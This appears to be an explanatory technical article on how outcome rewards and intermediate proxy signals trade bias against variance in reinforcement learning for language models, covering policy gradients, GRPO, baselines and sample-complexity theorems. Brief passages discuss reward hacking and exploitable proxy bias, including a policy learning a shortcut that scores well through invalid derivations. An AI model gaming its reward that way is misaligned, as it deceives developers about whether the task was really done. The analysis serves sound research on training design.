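# The bias-variance tradeoff between outcome rewards and intermediate proxy signals

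## What do bias and variance mean for a training reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers have long used it to train robots and game-playing programs, and now also use it to improve large language models at mathematics, programming and other tasks.

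An outcome reward is a single score given at the end of an attempt, for its result. An intermediate signal is any earlier score that serves as a proxy for progress towards a good result. Outcome rewards carry little information about which step mattered, so the training updates computed from them vary widely from one batch of attempts to the next. This variation is called variance. An intermediate signal can single out a step, but where the proxy is wrong, averaging over more attempts doesn't remove the error. This lasting error is called bias.

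### A ten-step problem

Suppose a language model has to solve an equation that takes ten steps, and an automatic checker scores only the final answer, giving 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model is the policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. The state is the problem together with everything the model has written so far. An episode is one complete attempt, from the first step to the final answer, and the horizon is the number of steps in an episode, here ten.

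What counts as a step is partly a convention. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the same solution might have ten steps if each line is a step, or a thousand if each token is. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, that many implementations treat the whole answer as one action, which makes the horizon one.

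The example is close to real practice. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training a model on mathematics, code and logic problems with two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning between the right tags. Nothing else constrained how the model reasoned, and an answer could run to 32,768 tokens, later 65,536. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A model can therefore learn from a reward given only at the end of a very long attempt, though the result doesn't show how much of the computation went into overcoming noise.

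At step four, the model can either make a substitution or expand the brackets. Suppose it does each half the time, and reaches the right answer in 80% of attempts after substituting and 20% after expanding. The value function is the expected future reward from a given situation under a given policy. Since the only reward here is a final 1 or 0, the value is the chance of finishing correctly, which is 0.5 just before step four. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average action in the same situation, so substituting has an advantage of +0.3 and expanding has −0.3. These numbers depend on the policy as well as the mathematics. A model that made fewer mistakes in long expansions would have different values at the same step, so value estimates become outdated as training changes the policy.

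In this example, each step's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it. When the advantages are added up over the episode, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the final mark minus the starting value. A model that begins with an even chance and gets the answer right therefore gains 0.5 in total. The mark determines that total but not how to divide it among the ten steps, which is the credit assignment problem. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, illustrates this with a smaller arithmetic problem. A model that wrongly answers 21 moves away from that whole attempt, but doesn't learn whether it got the order of operations wrong or made an arithmetic mistake.

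### The policy gradient

The usual way to turn rewards into updates for a language model is a policy gradient method. In words: raise the probability of each action in proportion to the reward that followed. In symbols:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, $J(\theta)$ for its expected reward, $T$ for the horizon, $R$ for the episode's reward and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the probability that the policy gives action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely, and $R$ scales the size of that move. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all the episodes the policy could produce.

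The formula comes from differentiating expected reward, which is the sum over possible episodes of each episode's probability times its reward. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of the sum is an average over episodes, which we can estimate by sampling. The log-probability of an episode is a sum over steps, and the terms that describe the environment drop out of its gradient because they do not depend on $\theta$.

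With an outcome reward, $R$ is the same at every step, so a decisive step four gets the same credit as a pointless step seven. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives the token-level version, in which every token in the answer gets the same credit. Other quantities can replace $R$ without changing the average update. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) lists several, including the action's advantage and the reward that comes after the action. The advantage is attractive because the update then raises an action's probability exactly when the action is better than average, and the variance is almost as low as it can be. But the true advantage is unknown, so training has to estimate it.

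Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method DeepSeek-AI used, makes a rough estimate of each answer's advantage by comparing it with other answers to the same problem. The policy writes a group of answers to each problem, and the checker marks them. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. In the usual outcome-reward version, that number applies to every token in the answer. DeepSeek-AI used groups of 16, on 32 problems at a time. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right one gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the rewards for that problem don't push the policy in either direction. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method, trains a second network, usually another copy of the language model, to estimate the value at each token. GRPO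 avoids the extra computation of training that network.

### The update as an estimate

The true gradient $g$ is an average over every episode a policy might produce, which is infeasible to compute. Training instead averages over a batch of episodes to get an estimate, $\hat g$, and moves the parameters by $\hat g$ times a learning rate. Another batch from the same policy would give a different $\hat g$. The variance of $\hat g$ is how much it scatters around its own average, and its bias is the distance between that average and $g$. A larger batch reduces the variance but not the bias, just as polling more golf-club members makes a poll less noisy but no more representative of all voters.

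Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, judge an update by its mean squared error, the average squared distance between $\hat g$ and $g$. It splits into squared bias and variance:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g - g\|^2 \;=\; \|\mathbb{E}[\hat g] - g\|^2 \;+\; \mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g - \mathbb{E}[\hat g]\|^2$$

This follows from writing $\hat g - g$ as $(\hat g - \mathbb{E}[\hat g]) + (\mathbb{E}[\hat g] - g)$, squaring it, and taking the expectation. The cross term vanishes because the second bracket is a constant and the first averages to zero.

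In step four, suppose a single parameter sets the log-odds of substituting rather than expanding, and the two start out equally likely. The gradient of the log-probability is then +0.5 when the model substitutes and −0.5 when it expands, and the true gradient is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The first estimate uses final marks, minus their average of 0.5. Each episode gives +0.25 if the model substituted and succeeded, or expanded and failed, which happens 80% of the time. Otherwise it gives −0.25. The mean is 0.15, which equals the true gradient, so the estimate is unbiased. Its variance is 0.04 for one episode and $0.04/N$ for a batch of $N$.

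Suppose instead that a second model scores step four as soon as it appears, and that its scores are slightly off: 0.76 for substituting and 0.24 for expanding, where the true chances are 0.8 and 0.2. Every episode now gives the same estimate, 0.13. The variance is zero, the bias is −0.02, and the mean squared error is 0.0004 at any batch size. The outcome reward's error falls to 0.0004 at 100 episodes and keeps falling as episodes are added, so the second model's scores give the smaller error only in batches of fewer than 100.

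Mean squared error is still a crude guide, because it ignores the direction of the error. Estimates of 0.305 and −0.005 are equally far from 0.15. The first is too large, which a smaller learning rate would correct. The second has the wrong sign, so it slowly but reliably trains the model to expand the brackets. The worst case is exploitable bias, an error in a proxy that the policy can find and use to raise its score without doing the task any better.

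Schulman and colleagues consider bias more harmful than variance. High variance requires more samples, whereas bias can prevent an algorithm from converging, or lead it to a poor solution, even with unlimited data. Their warning is right about the worst case, but many biases are mild. For example, GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and that mean includes the answer's own reward. Gong and colleagues show that, ignoring the division by the standard deviation, this shrinks the expected update to $(G-1)/G$ of its true size for a group of $G$ answers. With 16 answers, the expected update is one sixteenth too small but still points in the right direction.

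*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) classes the estimate as biased when rewards are divided by the standard deviation, and the distortion differs from problem to problem. A right answer's normalised reward is about 1 when half the group is right and nearly 4 when it is the only right answer among 16. Lambert notes that the division favours problems that the model nearly always or almost never solves, but that removing it gives less weight to rare successes on hard problems, which may be the ones most worth learning from.

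Variance has more than one source. Gong and colleagues analyse a version of GRPO that compares each answer's reward with the mean of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Its gradient estimate is unbiased, so all of its mean squared error is variance. Some of this variance comes from which problems are in the batch, and some from which answers the model samples. If the total number of answers is fixed, sampling more answers per problem reduces the second part but increases the first, because the batch holds fewer problems. The best group size balances these two effects and changes during training. Variance also tends to grow with the number of steps in a task, because the other steps make each step's effect harder to isolate.

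### Signals that arrive before the result

Designers who find the outcome reward too noisy have several kinds of intermediate signal to choose from:

- A critic is a learned estimate of the value function, which the algorithm uses to compute updates.
- A shaped reward adds a bonus or penalty at each step for some measure of progress, such as the change in an estimate of how near the solution is.
- A process reward model scores each step of a solution, often as correct, neutral or incorrect.
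- Partial credit rewards part of a task, such as meeting one of two constraints, even when the answer as a whole fails.
- A token-level signal from a teacher model scores each token by how much more or less likely a stronger model would have been to write it at that point.

These signals do not all measure the same thing. A critic estimates the chance of eventual reward, while the labels for a process reward model, as Lambert notes, indicate whether a step is correct, not necessarily whether the solution is on the right path. For example, a step that only restates an equation is correct but does not change the chance of success.

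A teacher's scores can differ even more from an outcome reward. Thinking Machines gives an example in which a smaller model was asked about ice cubes in a frying pan and treated the question as pure arithmetic, missing the point that the ice melts. The teacher gave its heaviest penalties to the tokens that began the phrases leading the model astray. It gave no penalty to the final answer, which was wrong but predictable from the text before it. An outcome reward would have penalized every token because the answer was wrong.

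### Wrong about the mark, or wrong about the goal

Two easily confused errors need different remedies. Proxy error occurs when the intermediate signal misestimates the outcome reward, as when a critic gives a high score to a line of algebra that will lead to a wrong answer. A misspecified outcome reward measures something other than what the designers want. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that even so-called verifiable rewards are often imperfect proxies for the goal. Mathematics checkers usually ignore the working and sometimes misread the answer, and the unit tests used to grade code are never complete.

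Suppose the designers in the step-four example want valid derivations, and substituting is a shortcut that gives the right number in 80% of attempts but uses a valid argument in only 10% of attempts. Expanding gives the right number in 20% of attempts, always by a valid argument. The true gradient for the final mark is still +0.15, which favours substituting, while the gradient for valid derivations is −0.025, which favours expanding. Averaging the estimates from a million final marks would give a value very close to +0.15. This estimate would be unbiased for the test score but badly biased for the designers' goal, and extra episodes would reduce its variance without reducing that bias.

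Whether a reward is biased depends on the target. With the same numbers, a process reward model that rewarded valid derivations and judged them perfectly would give an estimate of −0.025. That is a large bias if the target is the final mark, but no bias if the target is valid derivations, which is what the designers want. An experiment that checks a proxy only against test scores cannot distinguish this case from an ordinary error in the proxy.

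Claims that a signal is safe need the same care. Thinking Machines calls its teacher-based signal "unhackable" because a good score always means behaviour to which the teacher assigns high probability. As the company acknowledges, this holds only by the teacher model's standards, and a teacher with bad habits passes them on. DeepSeek-AI was more cautious about learned judges and kept neural reward models, for both outcomes and steps, out of its reasoning tasks. It had found them prone to reward hacking, which is behaviour that scores well on the training reward but badly on the intended goal.

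### Reward variance is a different quantity

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) define "reward variance" as the spread of scores across the outputs a policy gives to one prompt, and warn in a footnote against confusing it with the variance of the update. When each output scores 0 or 1, reward variance is $p(1-p)$ for a success rate of $p$. This is 0.25 for a model that solves the problem half the time and about 0.01 for one that solves it once in a hundred attempts. Quadrupling the number of independent episodes in a batch cuts the variance of the update to a quarter but does not change reward variance.

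Designers want low variance in the update, but not in the scores. If every attempt at a problem fails, reward variance is zero and so is every update, so the updates are steady but the policy learns nothing. Razin and colleagues prove that the time a policy needs to gain a given amount of reward grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of reward variance, so a thousandfold drop in that variance raises the minimum time tenfold. Their proof assumes exact gradients, so the slowdown occurs even without sampling noise. Training can therefore be slow even when a reward model ranks every answer correctly, if it scores the likely answers almost alike.

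## Why is learning from outcomes so noisy, and must it be?

### One decision among a hundred

An outcome reward mixes the effect of one decision with the effects of all the others. Suppose an episode has 100 independent decisions. At each one, the policy picks at random between option A, which adds 1 to the final score, and option B, which subtracts 1. The learner receives a record of the options picked, but only their total effect on the score.

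To estimate the effect of choosing A at the first decision, the learner can take each episode's total and flip its sign whenever the policy chose B there. Write $X_i$ for the value of decision $i$, which is +1 or −1, and $R$ for the total. One episode then gives the estimate

$$X_1 R \;=\; X_1^2 + X_1\sum_{i=2}^{100} X_i \;=\; 1 + \sum_{i=2}^{100} X_1 X_i$$

The 1 is the true effect. Each of the other 99 terms is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so it has mean 0 and variance 1, and the variances add because the decisions are independent. The estimate has mean 1 and variance 99, so its standard deviation is about 10, ten times the true effect. An estimate from a single episode has the wrong sign 42% of the time and is exactly zero another 8%. Averaging over $N$ episodes reduces the variance to $99/N$. Subtracting the average total, the simplest baseline, wouldn't help here because that average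 is already zero.

Now suppose a second model scores the first decision directly, and always gives option A a score of 1.3 instead of the correct 1. This step score has a bias of 0.3 and no variance, so its squared error is 0.09 however many episodes the learner collects. The outcome estimate reaches the same error when $99/N = 0.09$, or after 1,100 episodes. The step score is therefore more accurate on average only if the learner has fewer episodes than that.

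The same comparison works for any pair of signals. If one episode's outcome estimate has variance $\sigma_O^2$, and the proxy has variance $\sigma_P^2$ and bias $b$, the two errors are equal when $\sigma_O^2/N = b^2 + \sigma_P^2/N$. Solving for $N$ gives the crossover:

$$N^* = \frac{\sigma_O^2 - \sigma_P^2}{b^2}$$

Halving the bias quadruples the number of episodes for which the proxy is the better guide. Lengthening the episode also raises that number. With 1,000 decisions instead of 100, the outcome variance is 999 and the crossover moves to 11,100 episodes.

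The formula assumes a fixed bias, but a policy that trains on a proxy may drift towards the situations where the proxy errs most, which raises $b$ and makes the crossover occur at a smaller $N$. $N$ is also easy to underestimate. Training consists of many small updates, and noise in successive updates partly cancels, while a constant bias pushes the policy in the same direction every time. The relevant $N$ is therefore closer to the number of episodes over which the policy hardly changes than to the size of one batch. With batches of 512 episodes that all bear on the same decision, a run would pass 1,100 episodes in its third update.

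The formula also doesn't account for the direction of the bias, because it uses squared error. A step score of −0.3 for option A always favours the wrong option, yet by the formula it has a lower error than outcomes when there are fewer than about 59 episodes.

How fast the noise grows with length depends on whether the learner sees a reward for each step or only one at the end. *AlphaGo Podcast Errata* (Jang, 2026) corrects a podcast claim that treating each token as an action makes the update noisier than treating the whole answer as one action. With a single final reward, the two give the same estimate, because the same number multiplies every token's term. If the learner could see step rewards, treating tokens separately would reduce the noise, because the learner could leave out rewards that came before an action and so couldn't have been affected by it. In the 100-decision example,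 this would cut the average variance per decision from 99 to 49.5.

Jang also counts the terms in the variance of the whole update. An answer of $T$ tokens has $T$ variances and $T(T-1)/2$ covariances, so the variance could grow with the square of the length. With a pass-or-fail reward, it grows at most in proportion to length. Given the text before it, each token's gradient term averages zero, so different tokens' terms are uncorrelated and the variance of their sum is the total of their separate variances. That total grows in proportion to length, and multiplying the sum by a reward between 0 and 1 can't raise the variance above it. The variance in the 100-decision example does grow quadratically, to 100 × 99 = 9,900, because the spread of the reward grows with the number of decisions.

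An estimate can be this noisy and still be unbiased. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia et al., 2025) proves that if an answer's score is the (possibly discounted) sum of unknown token rewards, the score alone gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient for those rewards. The title is right about bias, but the estimate in the 100-decision example is also unbiased and still needs 1,100 episodes to bring its typical error down to 0.3.

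### When every attempt gets the same mark

Pass-or-fail rewards cause a further difficulty when success is very rare or nearly certain. A policy that solves a problem once in 1,250 attempts will usually produce GRPO groups with no success at all, and a group whose attempts all score alike gives no signal. If each of $G$ attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of such a group is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

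*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls this the silent-group rate.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports an extreme case, from a one-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Given a prompt with no worked examples, the model put 62.6% of its answers in the right format but got only 0.08% of them right. At that rate, 99.4% of groups of eight answers are entirely wrong, so only about 40 of the 6,400 groups in a 200-step run would be useful. Adding three worked examples to the prompt, without a larger batch or an intermediate signal, raised the success rate to 18.3%, at which 80% of groups contain both right and wrong answers.

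The formula is symmetrical, so a high success rate causes the same problem as a low one. At a 99% success rate, 92% of groups of eight are unanimous. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training runs, warns that the range of useful prompts shrinks as a model improves. It recommends recording the share of unanimous groups from the first step, because learning can stop while the other measurements look normal.

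Larger groups help but take more compute. By the rule in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, a group needs roughly $1/(8\varepsilon p(1-p))$ attempts at success rate $p$ for the average update to come within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of what a very large group would give. To come within 10%, a group needs 5 attempts when the success rate is 50% but about 126 when it is 1%.

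*EP-GRPO* (2026) lists other remedies. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, replaces unanimous groups with new ones, which keeps the updates informative but requires more sampling. GRESO saves computation by predicting which prompts will produce unanimous groups and skipping them. Neither method can teach a model to solve a problem it never solves. RL-ZVP can update the model even when all the rewards agree, because it builds advantages from the policy's uncertainty about each token. However, these updates inherit any bias in that intermediate signal.

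### Recovering step rewards from totals

The estimate with variance 99 wastes information because it treats the other 99 decisions as noise, although the learner knows what they were. Each episode gives an equation in which the total equals the sum of 100 unknown effects, with a plus sign where the policy chose A and a minus sign where it chose B. A hundred random episodes almost always give 100 independent equations, enough to solve for every effect exactly. So in this example, most of the noise comes from the estimation method.

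*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves a general version for offline reinforcement learning, where the learner works from a fixed set of episodes that an earlier policy collected. The learner uses least-squares regression to choose, from a class of candidate step-reward functions, the one whose rewards, added up over each episode, come closest to the observed totals. Any algorithm that needs step rewards can then use the fitted ones.

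Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ the same quantity computed with the fitted step rewards. With total rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the theorem says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $H$ is the horizon, $n$ the number of episodes, $|\mathcal R|$ the number of candidate reward functions and $C(\pi)$ a measure of coverage, and $\lesssim$ hides a constant. Because the error shrinks with the square root of $n$, keeping it constant as the horizon grows requires data in proportion to $H^3$. By this bound, a horizon ten times as long needs up to a thousand times as many episodes, which is far less than the exponential growth that many researchers expected.

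The result depends on two main assumptions, realizability and coverage. Realizability means that the class of candidates contains the true step-reward function. Coverage means that the old policy visited, often enough, every state and action that the new policy will use. It is measured by $C(\pi)$, the largest ratio, over all steps, states and actions, of how often the new policy takes an action in a state to how often the old policy did.

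In the 100-decision example, let the state be just the step number. If the old policy chose A half the time and the new one always does, the ratio is 2 at every step, so $C(\pi)$ is 2. Earlier analyses often compared whole episodes instead. The new policy produces the sequence of 100 A's $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) times as often as the old one. Jia and colleagues replace that ratio with the much smaller one for single steps.

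The regression can fit a total by overstating one step and understating another by the same amount, but these errors can't keep cancelling if many episodes pass through the same state. What happens after that state doesn't depend on how the policy reached it, so the errors before and after it vary independently. If the totals fit well, both must therefore be nearly constant. The theorem still guarantees only that a policy's total is right. If two decisions always occur together, no amount of data can show how to divide the credit between them.

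Language models fit these assumptions badly. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when actions are tokens and the state is all the text so far, coverage of single steps becomes coverage of whole episodes, because the last state contains the entire answer. This brings back the exponential ratio. To avoid it, a learner would have to treat many different texts as the same state, such as all partial solutions that have established the same equations.

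### The price of seeing only the total

Step rewards are useful even where the theorem applies. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) shows that when each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, a learner that sees only a noisy total needs on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one. The known lower bound for a learner that sees every step's reward is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. The hardest case in the proof is a fixed chain with one state per step and two actions, which closely resembles the 100-decision example. Noise in the totals rules out the exact solution from 100 equations, and the extra factor of $H$ comes from compressing the step rewards into a single number.

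Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), covers the related problem of training a verifier to judge whether a chain of reasoning reaches the right answer. Guo's theorem states that a learner with labels only on final answers needs more examples than one with labels on every step, by a factor that grows as $n/\ln n$ for a chain of $n$ steps. The formula gives a factor of 6.7 at 20 steps and 21.7 at 100. The gap requires a condition Guo calls chain non-redundancy, which means that two solvers can reason differently yet produce the same distribution of final answers.

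The 6.7 is the formula's prediction, although the thesis in one place describes it as measured. The experiment used MATH, a set of competition problems whose solutions averaged 14.3 steps, and found a factor of 4.8 ± 0.3. The formula gives 5.4 at that length, or 4.1 after a correction for wrong step labels. This measurement is better evidence than the theorem, whose two error bounds, one for each kind of label, both grow in proportion to $n$ and differ only in a logarithmic factor, so their ratio isn't $n/\ln n$. But the measurement covers only one average length, so it can't show how the factor grows with longer chains.

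### When the gap becomes exponential

Learning can take far more episodes when the outcome is not a sum over steps. In a chain with two actions per step, for example, an episode might score 1 only if every action is right. A random policy would then score 0 on almost every episode, and a 0 could mean that one step failed or that all of them did. Ren and Xie prove that learning from such data can take on the order of $2^H$ episodes for $H$ steps, which is about a thousand for 10 steps and $10^{30}$ for 100. This holds even when the environment is deterministic and the coverage ratio for single steps is at most 2.

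Letting the learner collect its own episodes does not always help. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that learns from outcomes alone in about $C_{\text{cov}}H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, ignoring the complexity of the reward and value functions it has to fit. The coverability $C_{\text{cov}}$ measures how well the best single dataset could cover everything the candidate policies might do. The algorithm has to fit rewards and values together, because a learner that fits rewards first and explores afterwards can get stuck, in the worst case forever, in situations where new data don't correct its mistakes.

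They also construct problems with only two steps in which $d$ numbers describe the reward function. A learner that sees both step rewards needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, while one that sees only their sum needs a number exponential in $d$. So the gap can be large even when the horizon is short. With only the sum, the learner faces a search problem as hard as one in which nearly every action earns the same reward, and it learns almost nothing until it tries an action close to the right one.

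Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, studies how the effect of an early step fades. Later steps can repair a mistake or spoil good work, so good and bad early states come to produce similar outcomes. Emadi assumes that each step preserves at most a fraction $\eta$ of the statistical difference between them, as measured by a quantity called chi-squared divergence. If the difference just after step $t$ is $\Delta^2$, at most $\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2$ of it reaches the outcome, and the number of episodes needed to detect it grows at least as fast as $(1/\eta)^{H-t}$. With $n$ episodes, a learner can judge only the steps within about

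$$H_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

of the end. For a million episodes and $\Delta^2 = 0.1$, that is roughly 110 steps if $\eta$ is 0.9 and 32 if it is 0.7. Doubling the number of episodes adds fewer than 7 steps in the first case. Sampling many continuations in parallel brings limited relief, because if their outcomes have a correlation of $\rho$, they are worth at most $1/\rho$ independent ones.

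This limit matters less for the final score than the exponential suggests. Steps that can't be judged from a million episodes change the success rate by less than about a tenth of a percentage point. Failing to credit any one of them lowers the score very little, although many small effects can add up. The limit is more serious for designers who want every step to be valid for its own sake, since a policy trained on outcomes can't learn to avoid errors that barely change the outcome. If nothing can repair an early mistake, its effect need not fade, so $\eta$ can equal 1 and the formula sets no limit.

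### How the theorems fit together

Jia and colleagues claim equivalence only up to polynomial factors in the horizon, such as $H$ or $n/\ln n$. Their result therefore allows a hundredfold difference in data, which may decide whether a project is feasible.

The exponential gaps arise where the theorem's assumptions fail. An outcome that requires every step to succeed is a product of step results, whereas the theorem needs a sum. Letting the state record whether any step has failed, and giving the whole reward at the end, restores the sum but violates the coverage assumption. A random policy completes ten steps without a failure once in 1,024 episodes and the best policy does so every time, so the coverage ratio is 1,024 and doubles with each further step. Likewise, the coverability in the two-step problems of Chen and colleagues must be exponential in $d$, or their algorithm would solve those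 problems quickly. Emadi says the fading-signal model also falls outside the theorem because its coverage ratio grows exponentially with the horizon.

The results also use different definitions of step supervision. For Jia and colleagues, a step reward is a share of the total score. When a checker marks only the final answer, every step before the last has a true reward of zero, so the step rewards add no information to the total. Even if a regression recovered them perfectly, another algorithm would still have to work out which early steps led to success. Guo and Emadi consider labels that record whether each step is valid, which is information the final mark may not contain.

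The lower bounds describe worst cases, and a trained language model rarely starts from one. Emadi notes in another context that a policy with 99% per-step accuracy completes a 100-step chain without error 37% of the time. Most GRPO groups would then contain both successes and failures. At 90% per step, the success rate falls to about 0.003%, so nearly every group contains only failures and provides no learning signal. The same task can therefore be easy or nearly impossible to learn from outcomes, depending on how good the policy already is.

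### The step rewards hidden in GRPO

Ordinary outcome training already provides some step-level signal. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, but answers to the same problem often begin with the same words. Suppose three answers share an opening and receive rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The opening gets one update from each answer, and the three updates add up to what they would if each answer had received the average reward of one third. That average is a rough, three-sample estimate of the chance of success after the opening.

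In *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, Sullivan and Koller (2025) prove that this holds for GRPO's whole objective. Training on outcome rewards gives exactly the same update as training with a process reward model that scores each shared stretch of text by the mean reward of the answers that contain it. The proof assumes one update per batch and a version of the loss that weights every token in the group equally.

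They checked how often answers overlap by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. With six answers per group, only 12 of 6,700 groups had no overlap. The resulting 99.8% overlap rate is weak evidence that answers share much text, because two answers that share only their first word count as overlapping. Shared stretches covered more of the text as training went on and the answers became more alike. But the two updates are identical, so describing one as the other removes no noise. Any stretch that appears in only one answer still gets that answer's final mark, and when answers diverge early, such stretches make up nearly all of the text.

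Sullivan and Koller also argue that GRPO handles shared openings badly. In one example, three of six answers share an opening and have rewards of 1, 0 and 0, while the other three each score 0.5. The opening's average of 0.33 is below the group's mean of 0.42, so GRPO penalizes the opening three times, once for each answer that shares it, even though it leads to the best answer. Their modification, λ-GRPO, divides each token's update by the number of answers that share that token (λ is their symbol for a set of answers with a common opening). In tests on two small models, λ-GRPO beat standard GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons and reached a higher peak accuracy on held-out problems in less than half as many steps.

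Those gains probably don't come from a more accurate gradient. The policy often uses an opening that appears in three answers out of six, so that opening has a large effect on expected reward, and counting it three times gives it the right weight. Dividing by the count biases the gradient towards rarer openings, though this may encourage useful exploration. The evidence for the gains is also weak, because each comparison uses one training run per method and the larger model's AIME 2024 scores are uncertain by about nine percentage points either way.

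## Which intermediate signals reduce noise without changing the goal?

### Why a baseline is safe

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward before it updates the policy. A quantity subtracted from the reward is called a baseline if it doesn't depend on the action being judged. Subtracting a baseline provably leaves the expected update unchanged.

In state $s$, subtracting a baseline $b(s)$ from the reward removes $b(s)$ times the gradient of the chosen action's log-probability from the update. Averaged over the actions the policy might choose, that term is

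$$\mathbb{E}_a\big[b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] = b(s)\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)} = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The action probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. We can take the baseline $b(s)$ outside the sum only because it is the same for every action. The proof doesn't require the baseline to be accurate.

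In the ten-step problem, the model substitutes or expands at step four with equal probability. It then succeeds 80% of the time if it substituted and 20% if it expanded. Without a baseline, only successful attempts produce an update, which is +0.5 in 40% of all episodes and −0.5 in 10%. The mean is 0.15, which is the true gradient, and the variance is 0.1025. Subtracting a baseline of 0.5 from every reward keeps the mean at 0.15 and lowers the variance to 0.04, so the same accuracy takes about 40% as many episodes. A bad baseline, such as 2, raises the variance to 0.60 but still adds no bias, because the mean stays at 0.15.

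A baseline that depends on the action can be much worse, even if it is more accurate. Suppose it equals the true chance of success after the action, 0.8 for substituting and 0.2 for expanding. The average mark minus the baseline is then zero for both actions, so the expected update is zero and does not teach the model to prefer substituting.

### The baselines now in use

The baseline is usually an estimate of the value function, which here is the policy's success rate on the problem. Training methods differ mainly in how they estimate it. The value function is not quite the best baseline, because, as *Shrinking the Variance* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains, the variance-minimising baseline also depends on the size of each answer's gradient, which takes a lot of computation to find. A biased estimate of the value still leaves the gradient unbiased, as long as the baseline is independent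 of the answer being judged.

GRPO's group mean doesn't quite pass that test because it includes the reward of the answer being scored, which makes the update slightly too small. The leave-one-out baseline corrects this by averaging only the other answers' rewards. If 4 of 16 answers are right, a right answer gets an advantage of 0.80 instead of 0.75, and a wrong one gets −0.27 instead of −0.25. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would bring back a bias. Zeng and colleagues cite recent work in which this division didn't improve results.

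With few answers per problem, leave-one-out is unbiased but noisy. If there are four, the baseline is the average of only three marks. The mean over the whole batch is much steadier, but it is too low for easy problems and too high for hard ones. Zeng and colleagues combine the two in a shrinkage baseline, which gives weight $1-c$ to the mean of the other answers to the same problem and weight $c$ to the mean over the other problems. For $n$ problems with $m$ answers each, the best weight is

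$$c^* = \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{v}{v+s}$$

where $s$ is the variance of success rates between problems and $v$ is the average variance of marks within a problem, divided by $m-1$. Take 64 problems with four answers each, the sizes they used in training. If half the problems have a 40% success rate and half 60%, $c^*$ is 0.88, so the baseline relies mostly on the batch. If the rates are 10% and 90%, it is 0.16. The method estimates $c$ from the other problems, so the gradient stays exactly unbiased. Shrinkage beat leave-one-out on mathematics benchmarks across the models they tried.

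A critic, such as PPO's value network, can supply a different baseline at every token because its predictions depend on the text written so far. If those predictions are used only as a baseline, they add no bias, however inaccurate they are. Their errors introduce bias when they also replace later rewards, as happens when λ is below 1. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a critic roughly doubles the memory and optimisation compute needed for training.

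Their alternative is a small linear model that predicts the success rate from the policy's internal states. Those states carry information about the answer the policy has just written, so using them to set that answer's baseline would bias the gradient. The policy therefore writes two independent answers to each problem, and the linear model predicts each answer's baseline from the internal states of the other. Because each problem needs only two answers, the batch can include more problems. When Choi and colleagues held the baselines and the total number of answers fixed, sampling one answer per problem gave a less noisy gradient than sampling eight answers per problem for an eighth as many problems. With equal computation, their method outperformed DAPO on a mixture of six domains.

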